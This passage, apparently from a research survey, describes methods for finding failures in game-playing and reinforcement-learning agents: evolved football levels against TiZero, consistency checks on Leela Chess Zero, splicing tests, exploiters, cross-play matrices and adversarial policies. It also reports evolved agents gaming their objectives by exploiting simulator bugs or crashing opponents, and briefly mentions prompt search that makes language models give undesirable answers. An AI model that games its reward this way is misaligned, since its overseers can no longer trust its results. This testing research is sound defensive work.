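They compared MADRID with two baselines. One drew levels at random and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference players in most positions. The other kept an archive but filled it with fresh random levels instead of mutating the stored ones. It did almost as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. A moderately bad level was therefore a useful starting point for finding a worse one, which supports evolving levels rather than repeatedly sampling new ones.

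### What MADRID found in TiZero

In about 90% of the levels in MADRID's archive, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games had no goal. The search selected these positions for high regret, so the figures don't measure how often TiZero fails in an ordinary match.

As references, later checkpoints of TiZero exposed larger regrets than earlier ones, and the built-in bots did about as well as checkpoints from the middle of training. MADRID found high-regret levels all over the field, and in the worst ones the ball tended to be near the goal that the reference was attacking. One level had a regret of 1.75 over four repeats, which means that in all but one of the eight games, either the reference scored against TiZero or TiZero conceded to itself.

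Luck probably raised some of these scores. Suppose the reference and TiZero each score from a certain level half the time and never concede, so the true regret is 0. Over four games each, the measured regret will still be 0.5 or more about one time in seven, and the archive keeps the highest scores. But Samvelyan and colleagues also watched the worst levels and identified 11 kinds of failure, which are harder to put down to chance:

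- TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave away a free kick. The references ran at goal instead and scored.
- In some levels, TiZero's players shot into their own goal without being under pressure. From the same positions, the references counterattacked.
- TiZero's defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and failed to stop a slow-running player with the ball. In one level, such a player walked past three of them and scored.
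- TiZero shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting, hesitated before shooting, or kept the ball when a teammate was better placed.
- It missed chances to reach a loose ball, and its defenders left attackers a clear path to goal.
- Sometimes the player with the ball ran back and forth without purpose, or the whole team ran back towards its own goal and left one attacker alone.

TiZero's players sprint all the time, which probably explains both the missed shots and the trouble with slow opponents. The weakness against slow opponents is the easiest to turn into an attack, because an opponent can choose to run slowly in any match. An unusual arrangement of 20 players that leads to an own goal is less useful unless the opponent can create it.

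Random placement can also produce formations that no match would reach. In addition, TiZero's network has a memory, which at the start of a level holds no record of the play that would normally lead to the position. Some of the failures may therefore come from the artificial start. Starting the network a few seconds earlier in a real match that passes through a similar position would help test this.

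MADRID only needs to run the target, and the same approach works outside games. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) also used evolutionary search to find varied prompts that make language models give undesirable answers.

### Chess positions on which a network contradicts itself

Measuring regret requires a reference player that sometimes outplays the target, which may be hard to find for a superhuman program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided this problem by looking for contradictions in a program's evaluations. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. A program that gives the two boards very different evaluations must be wrong about at least one of them, and a person can see this without knowing which is right.

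Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an addition program, which should return the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a), whatever that answer is.

The target was Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with tree search and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues first tested 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, not counting kings or pawns, and compared Leela's evaluations across seven rotations and reflections of each position. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180.

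Fluri and colleagues then replaced the random sampling with a genetic algorithm whose fitness was the size of the disagreement. Against the strongest setting they attacked, with 1,600 search nodes per evaluation, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random search. They repeated the run to check that the method was stable and got similar numbers. The second run also found a larger disagreement than any random search had found. It exceeded 1, the difference between a draw and a certain win.

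More search made Leela more consistent, but only gradually. In the random tests, an eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The weakness therefore extends beyond the network's initial evaluation of a position.

A wrong evaluation loses a game only if it leads to a wrong move, and positions with no pawns and so many pieces are rare in master play. A separate test, which used positions from a database of real games instead of evolved ones, gives better evidence that such errors matter. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations before and after the move it recommended. The two should be about the same. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended rook move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

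### Splicing recorded games

Researchers in software testing have used genetic algorithms to test networks trained by reinforcement learning for single-player tasks, and their methods also apply to games with an opponent. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) evolved whole episodes instead of only the starting position. An episode is the sequence of states and actions from one run of the network. Their method, STARLA, tries to splice two episodes into one that ends in failure.

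To join two episodes, STARLA has to find a point where they pass through similar states. It takes the target DQN's estimate of each action's future reward, divides it by a bucket size d and rounds up. Two states count as the same if all the results agree. With d = 1, estimates of 7.3 and 5.8 for two actions become 8 and 6, and so do estimates of 7.9 and 5.2. These two states match, so crossover can attach the end of one episode to the beginning of the other. A state with estimates of 7.9 and 6.1 does not match them, because its estimates become 8 and 7.

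Because simulation takes a lot of computation, the algorithm evaluates the spliced episodes without running them during the search. It uses three measures: low reward, a high probability of failure from a separate classifier, and a small gap between the target's scores for its top two actions. Mutation changes one state slightly, for example by shifting a position or a speed, and runs the target from there.

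A spliced episode is only a guess about what the target would do, so Zolfagharian and colleagues replayed the candidates at the end. When the target chose a different action from the one in the episode, they replaced the state it observed with the recorded one, and discarded the episode if the actions still differed. The two states were usually very similar, but a failure that needs this correction depends partly on a false observation and is weaker evidence than one from an unaltered run.

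STARLA and random testing ran the same number of episodes on two standard problems. In Cart-Pole, where the network moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a fault meant the cart ran off its track. STARLA found 2,367 faults on average and random testing found 1,789. In Mountain Car, where a fault meant the car crossed the left-hand border, the averages were 466 and 390.

These gains of 32% and 19% are modest, and the targets were easy to make fail. In random testing, the cart ran off the track in about a third of episodes, partly because the training reward did not specifically penalize this. The failures STARLA found still revealed patterns. In Cart-Pole, simple decision rules separated faulty episodes from normal ones with a median precision of 98.75%. One rule described the cart near the right-hand edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right, so that the network could keep the pole from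 falling only by driving off the track.

### Searching with a failure predictor

When each run of the target is slow, a fast prediction of failure can replace most of the runs. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents a system called INDAGO, which trains a small neural network to predict failure from records of the starting configurations used in the target's own training and whether the target failed in each. The search uses this prediction as its fitness function, and the target runs only on the configurations that the search finally selects.

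The three targets were neural networks that park a car, keep a humanoid robot walking and drive a car round a track. In the parking task, a configuration gives the target bay, the car's heading and starting position, and the bays that other cars occupy. Crossover might take the target bay from one parent and everything else from another. Mutation can follow the predictor's gradients to find the number in the configuration that most affects the predicted failure. This doesn't require access to the target network's internals.

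Biagiola and Tonella generated 100 configurations with each method and counted those in which the target failed. The last two methods in the table started from recorded training failures and used gradient-guided mutation:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random candidates ranked by the predictor | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
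| Genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but they were very similar. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the driving failures by the car's path and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread across the groups, where 100% is perfectly even. Hill climbing scored 87% and the genetic algorithm 13%. They preferred hill climbing, which improves one configuration at a time, because 11 different crashes reveal more about a controller's weaknesses than 42 similar ones.

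The predictor was useful without being accurate. In parking, it led the search to many more failures than chance would have, even though only 24% of the configurations it marked as failures in a held-out test were real failures.

Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the failing configurations were solvable. They resumed training on them, and each target learned to succeed. This showed, without needing a reference player, that the original failures were mistakes.

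In the parking task, rerunning the final network on configurations it had failed in training, except the earliest ones, produced 31 failures. This simpler test found more failures than either search method, which casts doubt on the value of the search for parking. In driving, the same test produced 13 failures, far fewer than the genetic algorithm's 42.

### Old labels and repeated failures

*DREAMTEST*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), identifies two errors in earlier evaluations of this kind. Both can make a failure search look more informative than it is.

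The first is the use of stale labels. A training log records how the network did at the time, and the network may have improved since, so a predictor tested against the old labels can get credit for predicting mistakes the network no longer makes. When Xu and colleagues ran the final networks on the logged configurations again, the result changed for 2.0% of them in parking, 7.9% in the humanoid task and 10.0% in driving. Failures were rare in parking, and 71 of the roughly 118 in the log (about 60%) were now successes. Some changes in the other two tasks could be due to chance, because those simulators can give different results from the same start.

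The second error is to count known failures as discoveries. Many searches begin with configurations that failed in training, and they can return one of these unchanged. In one driving experiment, a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 simulator runs, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and 3.8 were new. INDAGO's best results also came from searches that started with recorded failures, so they may include such copies.

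Xu and colleagues therefore ran the final network on every proposed configuration and counted a failure as new only if its configuration differed from every failing configuration in the log after rounding to four decimal places. A tiny change is enough to pass this test, so they also grouped the failures by behaviour. On average, the 3.8 new driving failures fell into only 1.1 groups.

Their own predictor, DreamTest, learns to simulate the target and its surroundings from the step-by-step training records. It generates several imagined episodes for each candidate configuration. For each episode, it multiplies the predicted failure score at each step by the probability that the episode ends there, then adds the results. It then averages these totals across the episodes. For example, if an imagined episode has a 20% chance of ending at a step with a failure score of 0.1 and an 80% chance of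 ending at one with a score of 0.9, its total is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. Imagining the episode mattered a lot in driving, where failure depends on how the car handles the road, but hardly at all for the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with three ways of choosing configurations. Ranking draws 3,000 random candidates and picks those with the highest scores, without any evolution. The table gives the average number of new failures in 50 simulator runs:

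| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest with a genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest with hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

DreamTest's best result beat the best alternative in every task, although the difference in the humanoid task was not statistically significant. The genetic algorithm was not clearly the best search method in any task. Xu and colleagues suggest that in the driving task, the accurate predictor kept the algorithm close to known failures, where small mutations led to the same crash again. A less accurate predictor may let the search move away and find new failures. An archive with separate cells, like MADRID's, addresses this problem more directly.

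### When the fitness function gives no guidance

The search for failing positions can also stall when the controller is very good. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that every successful run in Cart-Pole earns the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish a near-failure from an easy success.

Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, does not use evolution. The tester first says which values make the task hardest, such as a high starting speed in Cart-Pole. The method tries those values early, then picks each new value to be as far as possible from all earlier ones. If earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test uses 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The test after that uses 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The method needed less than half the testing effort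 of random testing.

The method uses even spacing because difficulty does not always predict failure. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network succeeded at a hard task and failed at an easier one. The tester must also know what makes a position hard, which is easy to judge from the speed of a cart but much harder to judge from the 42 coordinates of a football level.

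## Comparing attackers and controllers across many opponents

Researchers play every attacker against every controller and record the results in a cross-play matrix, because a win rate against one controller does not show whether the attacker would beat other controllers, or whether another attacker would do more damage.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose a researcher has three trained controllers and three attackers. Attacker A evolved against controller 1 alone, C against controller 2 alone, and B against all three. The table gives the attackers' win rates in per cent:

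| Attacker | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 | Row average | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 12 | 39 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 61 | 60 | 58 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| Column maximum | 95 | 65 | 61 | | |

The row average measures how well an attacker does against a controller drawn at random from the table, so it depends on which controllers the researcher included. Adding two near-copies of controller 1 would raise A's average from 39% to 61% and move A ahead of B. The row minimum is the attacker's worst result against any controller in the table. B leads on both measures in the current table, so it is the best choice when the controller is unknown.

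The column maximum is the highest loss rate that any attacker in the table inflicted on a controller, so it is a lower bound on what a best response would achieve. Each controller's worst result comes from a different attacker. If the researcher had kept only B, the best all-round attacker, the three controllers would look about equally weak, and controller 1 would appear to lose 60% of its games instead of 95%. Leaving B out would be just as misleading, because controller 3's highest loss rate would fall from 61% to 20%.

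Column maxima also depend on how hard the researcher attacked each controller. No attacker specialised in controller 3, which may be the only reason its maximum is the lowest. The researcher should evolve a fourth attacker against controller 3 alone, with as many games as A and C had, before calling that controller the safest.

### How many games each result needs

Each number in the matrix is an estimate. If an attacker wins 65 games out of 100, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true win rate:

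(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured win rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.65 and n = 100, this is (0.669 ± 0.095)/1.038, or roughly 55% to 74%. The simpler formula of p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives almost the same range here but breaks down at the extremes. For 100 wins in 100 games it gives a range of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

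A win rate is estimated more precisely from a long match than from a short one. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its network beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game by 189–67 and 32–18. The Wilson interval for the network's win rate is 68% to 79% in the longer match and 50% to 76% in the shorter one, so the shorter match barely rules out an even contest.

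In the matrix above, the worst results of controllers 2 and 3 differ by four points. With 100 games per pairing, that difference has a standard error of about seven points, so the table is not enough to tell which of the two is safer. Detecting a four-point difference would take about 1,100 games per pairing. The column maxima also need to be retested on fresh games, just as the winner of a search does.

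### Testing whether an attack transfers

B's row doesn't measure transfer, because B evolved against all three controllers. A test of transfer needs controllers that were not used in the search. The researcher should choose them in advance and not use their results to select an attacker, since that would make them part of the search. Kumar and colleagues followed this principle in Core War by testing their warriors on human-written programs that the search had not used.

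The most informative held-out controller is often a retrained copy, which has the target's design and training procedure but starts from different random weights. If a frozen attacker also beats the copies, the weakness probably comes from the design or training method. If it beats only the original, the weakness may be specific to the original's weights. Testing the attacker against controllers with a different architecture or training method can show whether the weakness is more widespread. For example, the attack on KataGo also won some games against other Go programs.

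Testing an attacker against a single copy of the opponent network is not enough, because its win rate can vary widely between retrained copies. Suppose it wins 90% of its games against three retrained copies and 10% against two others, with 1,000 games against each. The average is 58%, and an interval based on all 5,000 games would extend only about 1.4 points either side. That interval is precise for the average over these five copies, but it can't be used to predict the result against a sixth, which could be close to either 90% or 10%. The researcher should therefore report the result for each copy separately.

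Running the search again on each copy shows whether the training method regularly leaves some weakness, even if the weakness differs from copy to copy. Zihan Ding used this approach for video games in the 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, running each training method with five random seeds and then training three separate exploiters against each resulting player.

The thesis also shows an attack failing to transfer to a later version of its target. In league training, the population includes players trained to exploit the main player. In one snapshot from Street Fighter, one of these exploiters beat all stored earlier versions of the main player with high probability but lost to the current version.

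A search can specialise too much even within a single move. Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, plays out possible continuations before it moves and uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. It normally penalises moves that stray too far from the network's preferences. When Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) removed this penalty in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had with no search. They explain that the search had exploited quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

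### Equal budgets and useful baselines

To compare controllers, a researcher should attack each one with the same method, settings and number of games. Ding's thesis applies this rule to its exploiters. *NashPG* (2025), which trains networks to approximate equilibrium play, similarly trains a newly initialised exploiter for 10,000 updates against each frozen checkpoint. In its direct matches, *NashPG* also assigns seats at random over 1,024 games, so that neither side benefits from a better starting position.

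An equal training budget can still be too small. If the attacker's win rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final win rate mostly reflects when the researcher stopped training. In the Go experiments of Timbers and colleagues, the attacker eventually learned to beat AlphaZero at every search setting they tried, but it took much longer when AlphaZero searched more. A short test would have made the settings with more search look safe. Plotting the win rate against the number of training games avoids this problem by letting readers compare controllers at any budget on the plot.

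An attack method may also suit one controller better than another. Timbers and colleagues compared their own attacker with a poker-specific probe that assumes its opponent will always call, which explains the probe's success against a player who does. They also note that the probe sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet, even though the larger set of actions includes the smaller one. A matrix should therefore include attackers from several methods, such as one evolved and one trained by reinforcement learning.

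A win rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a player choosing random moves also wins 12% of its games against controller 3, A's 12% is no evidence of transfer. If an ordinary strong program beats controller 1 in 60% of games, B's 60% may reflect good play rather than a particular weakness in the controller. The strong program should also play the attackers, to look for the kind of cycle that Wang and colleagues used to show that their KataGo attackers were not simply stronger players. To check whether evolution helped the search, the researcher can compare its best attacker with the best of an equal number of randomly generated ones.

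### Why one rating misleads

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns match results into a single number per player. It predicts that player A beats player B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by a larger amount if the result was unexpected. This works if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player will also beat everyone the second player beats.

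Elo fails when strategies form a cycle. Suppose Paper beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Paper, each in 90% of games. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing.

Adding an exact copy of Scissors doesn't change how any strategy plays, but it gives Rock an extra opponent it can beat and Paper an extra one it loses to. The ratings that best fit the results then put Rock about 144 points above Paper, which implies that Rock should beat Paper 70% of the time. Rock actually loses 90% of those games, so an evaluator who trusts the ratings would pick the wrong winner.

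Randomised play can also make Elo predictions inaccurate, even without a cycle. Good Stratego players have to randomise, and Sokota and colleagues note that this can narrow the margins between them. If A leads C by 200 points and C leads B by 200, Elo predicts that A will beat B 91% of the time, but the true figure may be lower. Sokota and colleagues still use Elo to track training progress, though they consider it flawed.

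Ratings can also replace a better measure that is impractical to compute. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), which tests ways of training a population of strategies, measures exploitability in two-player versions of poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. For three-player Goofspiel, where calculating exploitability takes too much computation, it uses TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. TrueSkill places every player on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle either.

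### Nash averaging and its limits

In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with cycles and copies. The method treats the table of results as a game in which two imaginary players each choose a strategy and the table gives their payoff. It finds an equilibrium mixture of strategies for this game, taking the most evenly spread mixture if there are several, and scores each strategy by its result against that mixture.

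With Rock, Paper and Scissors, the mixture is one third of each. After a copy of Scissors is added, the two Scissors players get one sixth each. Rock still gains as much from Scissors as it loses to Paper, so adding copies can't change any strategy's score.

The method also works when attackers and controllers form separate groups. In the matrix at the start, one imaginary player picks an attacker and the other picks a controller. At equilibrium, the first player picks attacker B about 94% of the time and attacker C about 6%, which guarantees the attacking side a win rate of 58.4%. The second player picks controller 2 about 85% of the time and controller 3 about 15%.

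Attacker A and controller 1 get no weight in the mixture. This makes sense for choosing an attacker or controller to use in a contest, but it hides the worst weakness in the table, A's 95% win rate against controller 1. A researcher who wants to repair controller 1 should look at its column maximum instead. The mixture can also change if someone adds a truly different strategy, or if noise makes a few win rates wrong.

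α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues published in 2019, avoids choosing an equilibrium. It imagines a population in which everyone uses the same strategy until a rare mutant appears with a different one. The mutant tends to take over if it does well against the others. The score of each strategy is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run. In a symmetric rock-paper-scissors cycle, the population keeps moving from one strategy to the next, and each gets a third.

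### Ranking controllers by a trained exploiter

Another way to rank controllers is to train a new attacker against each one and compare how much the attackers win. Timbers and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a general measure called approximate exploitability.

The method was first tested on Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game for which the exact answer is easy to compute. Against one target, a network trained with A2C for 100,000 games, a best response would win 2.39 points per game. A nearly perfect equilibrium player won only 0.72, about 30% of that, while the learned attacker won about 2.23, or 93%. The network was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random, which its result against the equilibrium player did not reveal.

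A learned attacker makes sense only where the exact calculation is too hard. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds, while the learned attacker took 150 seconds. The attacks on AlphaZero used 68 of Google's specialised chips for a day. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods on games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc poker but still small enough for a program to visit every position. It reports exact exploitability for networks from five random seeds per method, so a weak attacker cannot distort the ranking of the methods.

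### Solly against four kinds of opponent

Solly, the network for Liar's Poker, has played humans, language models and trained exploiters. In this game, each player holds a hidden hand of digits and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands. *Beyond Reasoning* gives these results for a two-player version with three digits per hand:

| Opponent | Hands | Hands won by Solly | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
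|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | $19 ± 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | $9 ± 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± 3 |

Solly's win rate averages 52% across the four opponents, but its worst result is a clear loss to the exploiter. One hundred hands are too few to tell whether the humans did as well as the exploiter or much worse.

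The exploiters were small networks trained with DQN for a million steps, with a separate network for each seat. Making the hidden layers four times as large did not improve results, so network size was probably not what limited performance. In a three-player version, an exploiter facing two copies of Solly earned about 0.25 points a round against the most fully trained checkpoints. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 points a round. With three players, even an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee any particular score, so the 0.25 is useful for comparing checkpoints but does not measure their distance from perfect play.

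### Two-player Atari games

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) introduced Nash-DQN, a method for training players to resist exploiters. Nash-DQN estimates a table of values, one for each pair of actions the two players could take at a given moment. It then solves the table as a small game and trains the network on the equilibrium value. A second version also trains an exploiter alongside the main player.

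Ding's thesis compares both with four standard methods based on self-play or on populations of past strategies. Each method trained for 50,000 games, and then a DQN exploiter trained from scratch for 10,000 games against the frozen result. The exploiter's score is positive if it beat the target. The table shows the most resistant of the four standard methods in each game:

| Game | Best standard method | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
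|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 24.5 | −90.3 | 28.3 |
| Double Dunk | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Pong | 4.2 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Surround | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The exploiter beat all four standard methods in all five games, but it beat Nash-DQN only in Surround. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a player that hid in a corner. Hiding could work against an opponent that never learned to find the player, but the exploiter learned to find it and then scored heavily.

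The negative scores are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the games are symmetric. An attacker that copied the target exactly would average zero, and a best response must do at least as well. A score of −90 in Boxing therefore means that the attacker had not yet learned to play well. In longer tests of 50,000 games, the two Nash-DQN versions remained hard to exploit except in Double Dunk. The table shows results for the best-performing trained networks, so a network from a typical training run may be easier to exploit.

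### Ratings and exploiters in Street Fighter

In the same thesis, the Street Fighter exploiters that beat every training method were trained with PPO until they stopped improving. Their average win rates against these methods ranged from 88% to 100%.

The same methods differed much more in Elo rating. Among the players on the left side of the screen, the best from league training was rated 1682 and the best from independent PPO training 1082, a 600-point gap that puts the league player's chance of winning at 97%. Exploiters nevertheless won 94% of their games against the league player and 96% against the other, a difference well within the variation between runs. League training had produced a player that was much stronger against the rest of the population but not clearly harder to exploit. Human testers also beat the trained players fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking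 and then using a well-timed low kick.

### Was Ataraxos tested this way?

Sokota and colleagues do not report training an exploiter against Ataraxos. In their main test, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1.

The series was still a harder test for Ataraxos than an ordinary match. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks and paid him extra for wins and draws. He could therefore look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the public archive of the games, quotes another former world champion who considered this a large handicap for the program. Because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next, the games were not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would not be reliable.

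DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego network, had an easier test. It won 42 of 50 games on a website where its opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. In a public demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9. The opponents there were also stronger, so the lower win rate may have little to do with people looking for weaknesses.

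Sokota and colleagues also built a cross-play matrix of 22 checkpoints from Ataraxos's training, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, which suggests that training did not merely cycle through strategies. But every player in the matrix came from the same self-play run, and none had trained to beat a particular checkpoint. Ataraxos also won 97 to 99 games out of 100 against each of five older programs, but Sokota and colleagues treat these results only as a sanity check because they are so lopsided.

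A trained exploiter could play far more games than any human. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness, while Ataraxos finished 163 million games in training. That training cost less than $8,000, and the code is public, so many research groups could afford an attack on a similar scale.

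## Finding out which weakness a win exposes

A win rate measures how often the target lost but not why it lost. An attacker that wins 90% of its games may have found a pattern that the network misjudges, a bug in the simulator, or a move that crashes the target's program. Each needs a different repair, and a bug in the simulator may reveal nothing about the target.

### Six causes and their tests

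| Cause | Symptom | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | The target plays badly in situations unlike its training, whoever creates them | Let a random or motionless opponent create odd situations and see whether it also wins |
| A misjudged pattern | The target rates its position as safe until just before it loses, and the lost games share a feature | Remove the feature, change as little else as possible, and compare the target's evaluations |
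| A missing skill | The target fails at one kind of task against any opponent | Set the task directly, then supply the missing calculation and see whether the failures stop |
| Predictable play | The attack depends on the target making the same replies every time | Vary the target's choice among moves it rates almost equally and see whether the attack collapses |
| A fault in the simulator | Impossible movements or sudden jumps in score | Replay the moves in a corrected or separate simulator |
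| A fault in the controller's software | Crashes, timeouts or illegal moves | Run the same network in corrected software, or switch off the suspect part |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a longer list of causes for failed training projects, including faulty observations and badly chosen rewards. Checking the software and the simulator first makes sense, because analyzing the network won't explain a win caused by a crash.

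An attacker that has memorised one random seed looks much like one that exploits predictable play, so the researcher should change the seed before changing how the target chooses its moves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a related mistake in an experiment where evolved networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks scored well while ignoring most of what they could see. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to assume the opposite of its last result. Randomising the order solved the problem.

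Reading ladders in Go is an example of a missing skill. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and each side has only one sensible move each turn. The outcome depends on which stones lie at the far end. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Wang and colleagues report that many Go networks misjudge them, even with thousands of search steps per move. The developer of KataGo solved the problem by giving the network the result of a separate ladder calculation. TiZero's passes to offside teammates may also come from a missing skill.

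### Finding the decision that lost the game

A game can contain hundreds of decisions, and the target may have lost it long before the end. A strong Go player can work backwards to the last position from which the target could still have won, but that position is harder to recognise in a simulated fight between robots.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, automated part of this work. They trained a second network to decide, at each step, whether to keep the target's action or replace it with a random one. The network was trained to harm the target's results as much as possible while replacing only a limited number of actions. It selected the states in which a bad action did the most harm. Jiang and colleagues used these states to train stronger attackers by reinforcement learning, with reward functions written by a language model.

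The same method can help with diagnosis, but a critical state is not necessarily one in which the target made a mistake. Suppose the target wins 60% of games from some state, but only 15% if a random action replaces its own. The state is critical, but the target may have chosen the best action. If another action raises the win rate to 90%, the target's choice was a mistake. The researcher therefore needs to search for better actions as well as test random ones.

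### An evolved attack that crashed its opponents

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. According to Lehman and colleagues, most entries were ordinary search programs. One was a neural network evolved with SANE, an early neuroevolution method. The network took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move.

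The output units used an exponential function so that the network could express a wide range of coordinates. Doubling a unit's input from 7 to 14 raises its output from about 1,100 to 1.2 million, so a small change to the weights can send a move extremely far away. The networks evolved to make such a move immediately, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

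To record a distant stone, a program that stores every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high needs a trillion cells, while a program that stores only a list of stones needs one more entry. The attack therefore exploited how the opponents stored the board. It had no strategic value, because the distant stone would have wasted a turn against a program that did not crash.

This counts as an evolved attack because the attacker was a network produced by neuroevolution and its winning move was legal. But most of the targets were search programs, and a neural controller that stored the board the same way could have crashed too. If the fitness function counts every forfeit as a win, a search can settle on causing crashes without ever testing how well the target plays. Recording whether each game ended in five in a row, a crash, a timeout or an illegal move separates these forfeits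 from wins through play.

Evolution finds faults in simulators in the same way. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolution strategy that, while playing the Atari game Q\*bert, found a sequence of actions after which the game stopped advancing to the next level but kept awarding points. The record score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. During the development of NERO, evolved robots learned to walk up vertical walls by wiggling, which was possible because of a bug in the game engine. If an attacker used such a wiggle to get past a defender, its win would expose the bug in the engine rather than a weakness in the defender.

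### Humanoids that won by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked neural networks that control simulated robots in two-player contests. Each network receives the positions of its opponent's joints as well as information about its own body. The targets had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, and received a reward only at the end of each contest.

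In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacking blocker won 86%. The attacking blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the attacking goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

In the sumo game, a player who falls loses, so the attacker can't win by lying down. Instead, it knelt in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of contests, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

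The strange postures could have worked by physically obstructing the target or by confusing its network. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from the target. They replaced the part of the target's input that describes the opponent's position with a fixed value from a typical start, and left the target's weights unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won:

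| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker hidden from the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner made the runner play worse, as expected, but hiding the attacker made it win almost every time. If the attacker's body had been blocking the way, hiding it would not have helped, so the attack must have worked through the runner's observations.

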